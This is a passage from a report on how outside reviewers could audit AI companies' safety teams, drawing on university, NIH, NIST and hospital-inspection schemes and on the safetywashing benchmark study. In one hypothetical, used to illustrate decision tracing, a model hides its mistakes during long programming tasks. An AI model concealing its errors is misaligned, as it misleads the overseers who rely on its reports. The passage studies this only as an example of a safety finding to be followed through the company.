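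The kind of access researchers have to a model matters as much as when they get it. Researchers who can only send a model questions can study its answers, while those who can also inspect its internals and retrain it can test why it behaves as it does. With the training data, they may be able to trace an unwanted behavior to its source. The easiest way for a company to fake this access is to grant "full access" to a model that isn't its strongest, or to a finished version after the decisions worth studying have been made. A reviewer should ask for a list of every model in use inside the company, including versions with no public name, and check some of them.

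In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to create training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Outsiders would not normally have access to such a version, so the experiment is good evidence that at least some people doing safety research at Anthropic can work on models at an early stage. It doesn't show how many can, or whether they can do so before an urgent launch.

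### Freedom to choose questions and publish bad news

The reviewer should measure how much of the team's time goes to questions its own members proposed, and what happens when they want to publish something unflattering to the company. Project proposals with their authors and dates would show the first. For the second, the reviewer needs the log of publication requests and the first draft of each paper alongside the published version, to find out how many papers the company blocked, how long it held the others, and which findings were cut between drafts.

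The National Research Council observes that basic research usually needs a flat management structure and considerable individual freedom, while product development needs more hierarchy. A safety team inside an AI company does some of both kinds of work, so a panel shouldn't expect every researcher to choose every project. It should worry if nobody can ever start one that managers consider unpromising. Freedom to start projects is more useful in an organisation that also stops them. In a companion workshop, the National Academies listed questions for assessors that included whether the organisation has a way to end stagnant programmes.

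A company can fake openness by publishing bad news about retired models, because this doesn't threaten sales. The reviewer should compare the date of each critical finding with the period when the model was on sale. A 100 percent approval rate for publication requests also proves little, since researchers may submit only what they expect to get through. The U.S. Department of Justice has prosecutors ask whether companies use practices that tend to discourage reporting. In an AI company, these would include exit agreements like the ones OpenAI once had departing staff sign. Interviews with former staff, on terms that let them speak, would probably reveal more about this component than any log.

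### Influence on training and release decisions

A safety team can have good people, plenty of chips and complete freedom, and still have no influence on the developer's decisions. Its formal powers are a poor measure of that influence. A developer can easily write a right to block launches into its policy, and it gives up nothing if nobody dares to use that right. Counting delayed launches isn't much better, because a year without delays could mean that managers ignored the team or that engineers fixed every problem early.

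Decision tracing avoids some of these problems by following individual findings through the company. It has a precedent in the compliance guidance, in which the U.S. Department of Justice suggests testing a hotline for employees' concerns by "tracking a report from start to finish". Applied to a safety team, it would work like this:

1. The auditor lists everything the team found during a period, such as the year before the review. The list draws on lab notebooks, bug trackers and messages as well as formal memos, since the worried engineers at NASA had put their concerns in emails.
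2. The auditor takes a random sample from the list and adds all the findings that the team itself rated most serious.
3. For each finding, the auditor looks for what happened next and records a change, a reasoned refusal or silence.

Suppose the team discovers in March that a new model sometimes hides its mistakes during long programming tasks, and reports this in a memo. If engineers alter the training and retest the model before launch, the auditor records a change. If a named manager replies before launch with a dated note explaining that the behaviour is rare and that a monitoring system catches it, the auditor records a reasoned refusal. The manager may turn out to be wrong, but the note shows that somebody with authority considered the evidence. If the memo gets no answer and the model goes on sale in April, the auditor records silence.

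A high rate of refusals to act on research findings is not necessarily a bad sign. Researchers are sometimes wrong about what matters, and it would also be suspicious if a company acted on every finding. It is worse if the company doesn't respond at all, especially to the findings that the team considered most serious.

Small samples give only rough estimates. If 5 findings in a random sample of 20 received no response, the estimate is 25 percent, but the true rate across several hundred findings could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. This is enough to establish that missing responses are more than rare accidents, but not enough to rank two companies.

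A team can most easily fake a good result by controlling which problems are logged. It could log only problems that engineers have already agreed to fix, or fill the log with trivial ones. Some findings also never get written down because the researchers expect no response. The auditor can partly correct for this by also working backwards from a launch or an accident and asking what the safety researchers knew beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious place to begin.

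Tracing also can't prove that the team caused a change, since engineers may have planned it already. Comparing dates helps, because the team deserves little credit for a fix that engineers had scheduled before the team reported the problem.

### Quality and use of results

To judge quality, a panel should read a random sample of the team's work, including unpublished reports and failed experiments, because the easiest way to mislead it is to hand over only the three best papers. Counting papers has never worked well. The National Research Council notes that publication and citation habits differ between fields, that internal reports don't appear in the databases, that a paper may collect citations because it agrees with everyone else, and that "much can be written about a mistake." AI agents have made counting even less informative. Each of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study came with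 a short paper that included related work and at least five references.

The panel also has to decide whether work that the company calls safety research should count as such. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for benchmarks. They suspected that many "safety" scores rise whenever a model becomes generally more capable. A company could then train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

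They tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then calculated a single capability score for each model, using a standard technique that finds the one dimension along which the models' results differ most. This dimension accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Finally, they measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

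| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
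| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and by that standard the top four are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem, and verbal arguments had poorly predicted which ones did.

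Small choices in a metric can determine whether it measures calibration or mostly accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for calibration error alone. A company that reported the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration when its model had only become more accurate.

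A property with a high correlation can still be important. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods, for example, is better for its users whatever the cause. But Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. The models they tested date from 2024 and earlier, and several belong to the same families, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. They recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

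One way around the problem is to compare the same model before and after a safety intervention, as Chen and colleagues did in 2026. Ren and colleagues had considered this but doubted that it would last as a norm, because popular benchmarks create pressure to raise the score by any means. The check on general abilities in the Anthropic study rejects methods that make the model less capable, but it would not catch a method that improved safety scores by making the model more capable. Half an hour of training on one chip probably can't make a model much more capable, though a longer production run might. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmarks need replacing as models improve and the benchmarks become too easy.

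A reviewer can ask for capability scores alongside every safety improvement the company claims, and have the panel run a test the team has never seen. In the Anthropic study, optimising for a single benchmark produced no general improvement, so reviewers should give little weight to a high score on one benchmark.

Good results also have to reach the company's products. The National Research Council mentions first-class research organisations whose parents failed to capitalise on their breakthroughs. Auditors can measure the share of the team's successful methods that the company now uses by checking the code and settings with which it trains its current models. A mention in a launch announcement is easier to produce but weaker evidence.

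The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 would make a good test case. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that brought the early version of Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on an automated alignment audit. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. An auditor could check whether Anthropic used this approach on any later model and, if not, whether anyone recorded why.

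## How are universities and research institutes reviewed?

Outside experts review universities and research institutes every few years, often because a law or a funder requires it. The schemes differ mainly in who picks the review panel and whether a bad result costs anyone money.

### The European procedure

ENQA et al.'s *Standards and Guidelines for Quality Assurance in the European Higher Education Area* (2015) sets out the common European version, which education ministers approved in May 2015. (ENQA is the association of the agencies that run these reviews.) It covers teaching and learning and leaves research to other schemes, but many of those follow much the same four steps:

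1. The institution writes a self-assessment, or collects equivalent material, with supporting evidence.
2. Outside experts assess the institution, normally with a site visit on which they interview staff, students and others.
3. The experts write a report, which anyone can read in full.
4. The agency follows up on what the institution has done about the report.

The panel must include at least one student. ENQA et al. also want it to include academics and employers, and consider foreign experts desirable. Students are included because they know what the teaching is like day to day. The nearest equivalent on a panel reviewing a safety team would be a junior researcher from another organisation, who would know what it is like to wait weeks for chips.

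The agency appoints and briefs the experts, and must have a way to exclude people with conflicts of interest. A student union or an employers' group may nominate someone, but that person doesn't represent the group on the panel. The agency must be independent of the universities and the government, and undergoes an outside review at least every five years.

Before the panel finishes its report, the institution can point out errors of fact. If the draft says a department has 12 lecturers when it has 15, the panel corrects the number, but a judgment that 15 is too few stays in even if the department disagrees. An institution can file a complaint about how the reviewers behaved. To overturn a formal result, it has to appeal and show that the evidence was unsound or that the agency misapplied its criteria or procedures.

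These standards describe how to run a review and require the agency to publish its criteria beforehand. They are not standards for quality, as ENQA et al. state, so copying the procedure would not give auditors the standard for safety research they lack.

A revision is nearly complete. The Bologna Follow-Up Group (BFUG), which prepares the ministers' decisions, approved a final draft on 5 November 2026, according to ENQA's web page *ESG*. Ministers are due to vote on it in May 2027, and the 2015 version applies until they adopt the new one. BFUG's *ESG 2027 Draft for Discussion* (March 2026) made in-person visits the norm, though interviewees could still join online. It also required that institutions get a chance to correct errors of fact, which the 2015 version only advises, and had a different part of the agency hear each appeal. Two more drafts followed, so the final wording may differ.

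### The Dutch research reviews

In the Netherlands, every university research group undergoes a review every six years, as do the national institutes of the Royal Academy (KNAW) and the research council (NWO). The rules are in VSNU, KNAW and NWO's *Strategy Evaluation Protocol 2021–2027* (2020); VSNU was the association of Dutch universities. A committee judges each research unit on three criteria:

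- **Research quality:** what the unit has added to scientific knowledge over the past six years, and its standing in the field.
- **Societal relevance:** what effect the research has had outside science, and who has taken it up.
- **Viability:** whether the unit's aims for the next six years still matter, and whether its plans, leadership and resources are good enough to reach them.

Viability is probably the criterion a safety team would most need to be reviewed on, though universities take it for granted more than any other. A committee reviewing the viability of OpenAI's Superalignment team in late 2023 would have had to compare the team's four-year research plan with the computing power it was getting each quarter. The committee might have spotted the mismatch about six months before the team's leaders resigned.

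The committee also looks at how the unit works, including its openness about data and methods, its training of doctoral candidates and its staff policy. Under the heading of academic culture, the unit has to reflect on whether it makes possible "an independent and critical pursuit of science", which is close to what this report calls freedom.

The unit writes a self-evaluation of at most 20 pages, excluding appendices and case studies. This should be a connected argument that sets out the unit's aims, how it pursued them, and the evidence that its approach worked. The unit chooses its own indicators but must explain why it left out any that are common in its field. It also analyses its strengths and weaknesses for the years ahead.

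The committee then judges the unit against its own aims. This is fair to a small group with narrow aims, but it also makes it easy for a group to succeed by aiming low. A safety team could fully meet its own aim with tests that reveal nothing. VSNU, KNAW and NWO partly guard against this by including in the evaluation whether the aims are sufficient and appropriate. A committee reviewing a safety team would have to start by assessing its aims in this way.

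#### Who sits on the committee

The board of the university or institute commissions the review, writes the committee's instructions and appoints its members. It may ask the unit under review to nominate a chair and members. Before appointing them, it shows the unit the final list and asks whether these people are capable of judging the research. The committee must include a doctoral candidate and an early- or mid-career researcher, and may include someone from outside academia. An independent secretary who knows the procedure assists the committee but has no say in its judgment.

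Letting the unit suggest reviewers helps to find people who understand the work, but it also gives the unit more influence over the choice than the European teaching reviews allow. This is perhaps acceptable at a university, because its board usually has no reason to want a flattering report on one weak department. An AI company's board would have such a reason if the report might reach a regulator or a court.

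Before the visit, each member signs a statement of impartiality. Members should consider interests such as family ties, friendships, personal quarrels and having supervised someone in the unit. They should also consider whether they could gain materially from the unit, and whether they have collaborated with its researchers in the past three years or plan to do so soon. VSNU, KNAW and NWO write that an expert may well have a working relationship with the unit, and ask members to consider honestly whether they can still judge it independently.

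#### The visit and the report

The committee gets the documents at least four weeks before its visit, which lasts one or two days. KNAW's *Manual for research assessments SEP 2021-2027* (2023) limits visits to KNAW's own institutes to two consecutive days and adds a meeting with the works council, which represents the staff. Committee members typically begin by comparing first impressions in private. They then interview managers, group leaders, other staff and doctoral candidates, and may take a tour. They meet in private again to reach a provisional judgment, and the chair often gives the unit a short summary before leaving.

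The interviews are meant to verify and supplement the self-evaluation, and the committee must speak to a varied group of researchers without supervision. However, the unit under review drafts the interview schedule. The chair can ask for changes, but a chair who doesn't know the staff can't tell who is missing. In a company, the auditors should pick the interviewees themselves from a full staff list that includes people who have recently left or changed teams.

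The protocol contains invented passages that show committees how to write sharp criticism. In one, a university has clear policies on diversity, research conduct and talent management. After open discussions with doctoral candidates, postdocs and other staff, the committee concludes that these policies are "still not daily practice" when the unit hires and promotes people. This is a clear case of decoupling, which the committee found by comparing the written policies with what junior staff said. Although the example is invented, it shows that the designers of the Dutch system expected visits to reveal such gaps between policy and practice.

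The evaluation of each unit is about five pages long, plus a one-page summary. The unit corrects factual errors and may write a response. The board then has to publish its position on the report and say what it will do. The committee's report, the board's position and a summary of the self-evaluation are all public within six months of the visit.

An unfavorable review carries no automatic penalty. The board and the unit discuss the follow-up at least once a year, and the board's annual report must list the main recommendations and what the board has done about them. Leiden University's *Research assessments* describes how each institute and its faculty board evaluate progress together every year. VSNU, KNAW and NWO advise against a second outside review halfway through the six years because reviews take up so much of researchers' time.

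Committees give their judgment in words, and KNAW's manual does not allow scores. Written judgments are not always informative, though. According to NWO-I's *2023 Evaluations of NWO Institutes*, committees reviewed nine of the research council's institutes at the end of 2023 and rated them "excellent". All nine may deserve the rating, but a reader has to go through the full reports to find out whether any of them is struggling.

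A new Dutch protocol applies at all universities from 1 January 2027. NWO-I writes that reviews of the KNAW and NWO institutes will consider each institute's national role in addition to quality, societal relevance and viability.

### Scores and funding in Britain and Germany

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades research at universities, and their funding depends on the grades. In 2021, universities submitted research outputs (mostly articles and books), case studies of their research's impact outside academia, and a statement about their research environment. Panels for 34 subject areas graded each part on a scale from four stars, for world-leading work, down to one star or unclassified. Outputs counted for 60 percent of the result, impact for 25 percent and environment for 15 percent.

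Suppose half of a department's outputs earned four stars, along with 40 percent of its impact and 20 percent of its environment. Its overall four-star share would be:

0.60 × 50% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.15 × 20% = 43%

In England, the funding formula then gives four-star work four times the weight of three-star work, and anything below three stars earns nothing.

The panels make no site visits and read what the universities choose to send. This would be a serious weakness in a review of a safety team, because a company could submit only its best work. The impact case studies are still worth borrowing, provided the auditor picks the cases. Each one has to trace a specific piece of research to a specific change and supply evidence for the link, much as an auditor would in decision tracing.

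The next exercise is due in 2029. The funding bodies have been arguing with universities about how much the research environment should count, and they paused preparations in autumn 2025. Under the plan they announced that December, outputs would count for 55 percent, impact for 25 percent and a renamed section on strategy, people and environment for 20 percent. An earlier plan had given people and culture 25 percent. Critics doubted that panels could measure culture fairly. That worry is reasonable, and any auditor who wants to grade a safety team's freedom will share it.

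Germany's Leibniz Association has roughly a hundred research institutes, which the federal and state governments fund jointly. A panel of outside experts reviews each institute at least every seven years. The panel reads the institute's account of itself, visits, and writes a report. The association's Senate then publicly recommends whether the governments should continue the funding. If the Senate has doubts, it can ask for another review after three or four years.

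Reviews sometimes lead to a recommendation to end an institute's funding. In 2016 the Senate of Germany's Leibniz Association advised the federal and state governments to end their joint funding of ZB MED, a large medical library and information centre in Cologne. ZB MED left the association but kept operating with other public funding.

The German threat wouldn't work on a safety team. If a panel finds that a team is weak because the company gives it too little computing power, cutting the team's budget punishes the wrong people and makes the problem worse. It might even suit a company that wanted to get rid of the team. The penalty would have to withhold something the company's managers want, such as permission to launch.

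### Research groups inside larger organisations

Unlike a university department, which exists to teach and do research, a safety team is a small part of a company that exists to build and sell something else. It is funded from an internal budget, and its managers are responsible for much more than research. Two American schemes review research groups whose position is closer to that of a safety team.

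#### The NIH's Boards of Scientific Counselors

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends most of its budget on grants to outside scientists and roughly a tenth on research by its own employees. These staff scientists mostly don't compete for grants. Their institute gives them staff, space and money, which removes the usual check on whether the work deserves funding. The Boards of Scientific Counselors, panels of outside experts attached to the various institutes, provide that check.

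Under NIH policy, a board reviews each principal investigator (the head of a research group) at least every four years. The investigator writes an account of what the group has achieved since the last review, what it plans to do next and what resources it uses. The board, often joined by extra specialists, then visits for one to three days to hear from the investigator and ask questions. It usually also talks to trainees and staff scientists without the head of their group present, since a postdoc is unlikely to report a lack of supervision with the supervisor in the room.

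The reviewers give more weight to the past work than to the proposal. They consider how significant and original the work is, whether the group is productive for what it costs, and how well the investigator trains junior people. They then advise the institute to increase, maintain or reduce the group's resources. The institute's scientific director responds to the advice and makes the decision. After a bad review, an investigator can lose staff and space, and in the worst case the institute closes the group.

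This kind of review would be valuable for a safety team mainly because it connects judgments about the work to the resources the work receives. At a company with five safety groups, a board of this kind could report that one group does excellent work with a tenth of the computing power it needs, and that another has produced nothing useful for three years. The company would have to answer both points in writing.

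The public would learn little of this, however, because the NIH keeps its reviews of individual scientists confidential. The boards also depend on the organisation they advise. In spring 2025 the Trump administration dismissed dozens of board members before their terms ended. A company could presumably dismiss members of a panel it appoints in the same way, and with less publicity.

#### The National Academies' panels at NIST

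The National Research Council wrote its 2012 guidance for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Since 1959, NIST has paid the National Academies, a private nonprofit that advises the government, to assess its laboratories. NIST sets the questions, and the National Academies choose the panel members, screen them for conflicts of interest, and have other experts review the report before publishing it.

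NIST's director has generally asked the panels to assess four things:

- how the technical work compares with the best of its kind in the world
- whether the staff have the right expertise for the laboratory's aims
- whether the budget, facilities, equipment and number of staff are adequate
- how well the results reach the people who are supposed to use them

A panel typically spends two or three days at the laboratory. Its members hear presentations, see the equipment and question researchers and managers, then discuss their conclusions in private. The report covers programmes and facilities but doesn't grade individuals.

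These questions cover four of the six components of research capacity fairly well: people, equipment (for a safety team, computing power), quality and the use of results. They leave out the freedom to pursue unwelcome questions and whether the parent organisation changes its mind when researchers object. That is understandable at NIST, where research on subjects such as the properties of steel doesn't normally interfere with the Department of Commerce's plans. At an AI company, this omission would matter most, because a safety team that existed for show could pass all four questions if it had good researchers, plenty of computing power and a few methods that engineers found convenient.

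The panels have no power over NIST's budget. They can report that a building leaks or that a group is too small, and the director and Congress can ignore them. But their reports are public, so anyone can see when a director ignores the same recommendation twice.

An audit of safety research could combine the two schemes. As at the NIH, reviewers would talk privately with junior staff and give the company specific advice on resources, which it would receive in full. The public would get a report like those on NIST's laboratories, written by people the company didn't choose, that would judge whole programmes without discussing individual researchers.

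### Moving the procedure into an AI company

All these schemes depend on reviewers being trustworthy with what they see. The Dutch committee members promise not to use confidential information for their own benefit, which is probably enough to protect an unpublished paper on medieval trade. But a new way of training AI models could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and even a well-intentioned expert would remember it after the review. Some evidence would therefore have to stay on the company's premises, and researchers from rival developers mostly couldn't see it.

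That makes the shortage of peers worse. Suppose 30 people in the world could judge a team's main line of research. Twelve work for competitors, eight have collaborated with the team in the past three years, and five own shares in the company or used to work there. That leaves five, some of whom will be busy. An auditor could relax the rules for some members, as the Dutch do, or add experts from neighbouring fields such as computer security, who know less about the subject but have fewer ties to its researchers. Doing some of both is probably best, as long as the report states every member's ties.

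The Dutch protocol normally covers only units that have existed for at least three years, so it would not have covered the Superalignment team, which lasted about ten months. Even a team that was reviewed might dissolve before the report appeared six months later. An AI company would need shorter, more frequent reviews, perhaps a small one every year and an extra one whenever it reorganises or loses a safety team. The Dutch concern about workload also applies, because the audit would reduce the company's capacity for safety research if researchers spent two months of every year on self-evaluation.

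Finally, academic visits are too short for the checking that a company requires. University panels mostly read documents and talk to people. They rarely have to suspect that a department has relabelled its staff or borrowed computers for the month of the visit. If it takes half a day to trace one research finding through a company's messages and release decisions, 20 findings take ten working days. Somebody would have to do this tracing, and go through the computing logs, before the panel arrives. The panel could then spend its two or three days on questions arising from the records.

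| Tool | What it can show about a safety team | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment report | What the team is trying to do, and whether its plans fit its resources | Free choice of indicators, since a company could choose headcount and its best papers |
| Panel of peers | Whether the research is sound and the tests are the right ones | The supply of independent experts, many of whom work for competitors or have ties to the team |
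| Site visit of one to three days | Whether the self-assessment matches what staff describe | The length, which is too short to trace findings or check computing logs |
| Private interviews | Whether junior researchers get models and chips in time, and whether they dare to report bad news | The safety of speaking openly, because company staff may risk their equity or be bound by confidentiality agreements |
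| Grades | How one team compares with another | The large number of comparable departments, since there are only a few frontier AI developers |
| Correction of factual errors | Whether the panel has misunderstood a record or a date | The low stakes, because a company has more reason to dispute true but damaging findings |
| Published report | What the panel concluded, and on what evidence | Publication in full, because some of the evidence would reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses |
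| Follow-up | Whether the company provided what the panel recommended | The cycle of four to seven years, which is longer than many safety teams last |
| Loss of funding | Whether anybody will act on a bad result | The target, because a budget cut would hurt the team and could leave the managers responsible untouched |

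## How well do self-assessments and site visits find weaknesses?

Counting the weaknesses a review missed requires finding them later by other means, which seldom happens with research groups. The evidence is therefore patchy, and most of it comes from university teaching, pollution control, hospitals, a nuclear reactor and an aircraft manufacturer. None of it concerns AI companies, and only the work on peer review and the British research assessments deals with the quality of research.

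### Self-assessment

Between 1995 and 2001, teams of academics visited departments at English universities and colleges to grade their teaching. Each department first wrote a self-assessment that set out its aims. The visitors then gave the department up to four points on each of six aspects, such as curriculum and student support, for a maximum of 24. The averages in this table come from Baty's *Good teachers or great stage managers?* (2002), and most of the percentages come from Times Higher Education's *TQA devalued by grade rises* (2001).

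| Round | Average score | Departments scoring 22 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 20.06 | 24.8% |
| 1996–98 | 20.44 | 33.9% |
| 1998–2000 | 21.70 | 60.5% |
| 2000–01 | 21.12 | more than half |

Of 1,916 departments, the visitors failed 15, or 0.8 percent.

Teaching may well have improved. Peter Williams, who ran the agency responsible for the reviews, argued that the prospect of a visit had made academics think hard about their courses. But departments also learned to prepare for the reviews. Geoffrey Alderman, who had chaired one of the early review teams, went on to run courses for departments that wanted better scores. He told Baty that these courses taught departments to leave out of the self-assessment any aim they couldn't show they had met, and never to let inspectors walk about alone. He also said he had told departments to hire better lecturers to replace their weak ones for about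 a fortnight. This is one man's account, and Alderman was a critic of the scheme, but Williams himself admitted there might be some truth in the charge that the reviews were "as much about theatre as quality".

The visitors' standards also seem to have changed. Aldridge, who assessed departments in May 1995, recalled that the funding council then regarded a score of 24 as perfection, which by definition nobody could achieve. According to Times Higher Education, 13.2 percent of the departments in an early batch of reports from the 1998–2000 round scored 24. In *Recounting the scores*, Cook, Butcher and Raeside (2006) found marked grade inflation and large differences between subjects. They also noted that nobody had ever checked whether different teams were marking to the same standard. Since each round covered different subjects, the rising average doesn't show that any department improved.

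In veterinary medicine, 12 reviewers judged four departments and gave the top mark 23 times out of 24. All four departments may have been excellent, but reviewers in a small field usually know the people they are reviewing, which may have made them more lenient. The same could happen in AI safety research, which is also a small field.

Alderman's advice about aims would work just as well for a safety team. A team that tried and failed to learn whether a model deceives its users could state its aim as "publishing evaluations of honesty" and meet it in full. A reviewer could catch this by asking for the plans the team wrote a year earlier, before it knew how the work would turn out.

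Critics also found some of the scheme's results absurd. Times Higher Education's *A quality game where cheating is allowed?* describes how Leeds University failed in communications and media studies with 20 points, while Sandwell College passed in the same subject with 13. Leeds failed automatically because it had received the lowest mark on one aspect. That rule has some merit, because a safety team could earn a respectable total while having no influence.

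Research on pollution is more encouraging about self-reporting. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that did so later complied better and improved their environmental performance. But in an earlier version of the paper, they found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records and none at those with worse histories.

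These firms chose to come forward, so their reporting may reflect good intentions they already had. Regulators also scrutinized the self-policing facilities less, and less frequent inspections find fewer violations. Toffel and Short also reported a fall in accidental toxic releases, which is harder to attribute to reduced scrutiny. In *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Short said that companies are more likely to keep such promises under certain conditions, and that monitoring them is more effective than warning them.

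An AI company that voluntarily reports its safety team's failures therefore deserves some credit. But the evidence is weakest for companies with a poor record, the ones a reviewer would worry about most.

### Panels of experts

Research on peer review gives some reason to doubt that two equally expert panels would reach the same verdict on a safety team. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers rate 25 applications for medical research grants. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. In related work, Pier's group found that reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussing an application, while the scores of separate panels moved further apart. A panel's unanimity may therefore be only a result of its members'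 discussion.

AI researchers have run a similar test on themselves. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 percent. The conference accepted about 22.5 percent of papers. Two committees that drew lots at that rate would have disagreed about

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 35 percent

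of the papers, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

These experiments probably understate how reliable a review of a safety team would be. The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in Pier's study, so the reviewers were ranking good work against good work. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS experiment, later concluded that the committees were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. A panel that only has to distinguish serious research from empty research has an easier job. It should still be wary of fine rankings, and two members could each write down a judgment of the same work before the panel discusses it.

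Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence if the organisation controls what they read. For the 2014 round of the UK's Research Excellence Framework, universities chose which academics to submit, so they could leave out their weaker researchers. An academic was eligible if the university employed them for at least a fifth of full time on 31 October 2013. The university could submit up to four of each academic's publications, including ones written at a previous university. It could therefore hire a famous professor for one day a week shortly before that date and get credit for years of their earlier work.

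Nicholas Stern, the economist who reviewed the exercise for the government, recommended in 2016 that universities submit all their active researchers. The 2021 rules largely followed this but cut the number of publications to an average of 2.5 per full-time researcher. Universities therefore had less freedom to choose which researchers to submit, but more freedom to choose which papers. The share of work with the top grade rose from 30 percent in 2014 to 41 percent in 2021. Some of that rise may be real improvement, but the rule changes make it impossible to tell how much.

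An AI company could do the same by giving a well-known safety researcher a small contract a month before a panel arrives, which is another reason to check payroll and project records for the whole year.

### Site visits

Most American hospitals are accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these visits to study how observation affects care. The study covered admissions from 2008 to 2012 at 1,984 hospitals under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It compared patients admitted during an inspection week with patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. Hospitals couldn't choose the inspection week, so the two groups should have been alike, and they were alike in personal characteristics,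 reasons for admission and procedures.

Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of about 1.46 million patients admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). That is about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted during inspections, with a range of about 25 to 540. To test whether chance could explain the drop, Barnett and colleagues assigned the inspections to random dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the resulting changes. Mortality fell further at major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent.

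Barnett and colleagues also found that mortality returned to its earlier level when the inspectors left. The items on the inspectors' own lists hardly changed. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that there was no difference in hospital-acquired infections, which better hand-washing might have reduced. The researchers guess that doctors and nurses simply concentrate harder when someone is watching.

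So even on a surprise visit, reviewers see an organisation that is doing better than usual. This need not involve deceit, since the patients did survive more often during the visits. Barnett and colleagues didn't measure whether the inspectors found the hospitals' weaknesses. At an AI company, a safety researcher who normally waits three weeks for chips might get them within an hour while the panel is in the building, because a manager is paying attention, but the log of the previous month's requests would still show the usual wait.

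If inspectors find weaknesses and hospitals fix them, patients should do better where inspection is more thorough. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 that relied on inspection by a state agency. The data covered 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or older for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery.

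| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | below 0.001 |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |

Lam and colleagues were making four main comparisons, so they decided in advance to count a difference only if its P value was below 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05. The difference in deaths from medical conditions did not meet that threshold, and they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the confidence interval for the difference, 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, is weak evidence of a benefit. Patients rated the accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars out of five against 3.4.

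Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, defended the Joint Commission. He objected that 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and insurance claims don't record how ill each patient was. He also calculated that the measured difference would mean 12,000 fewer deaths among three million patients, but this treats an uncertain difference as a proven effect. Lam and colleagues had adjusted for hospital size, teaching status and patients' other illnesses. They expected any bias to favor accredited hospitals, because richer hospitals are more likely to seek accreditation. Neither side can measure the size of the bias it describes.

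A more basic limit for audit design is that the study can't show whether inspection is better than none. State agencies also inspect hospitals every year without warning, so the study compared two kinds of inspection. One reading of Lam and colleagues is that the two kinds have become similar in their methods and effects.

Studies from elsewhere don't settle the question either. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found benefits for patients' health and five that found none. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after South Korean hospitals gained accreditation. But that was a before-and-after comparison, and treatment may have been improving anyway. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails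 to improve the quality of healthcare* used a controlled design and found no significant gains in effectiveness, efficiency or safety.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the more than six inches of steel that should have held it upright. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was left to hold back the pressure, and it was not designed to do so.

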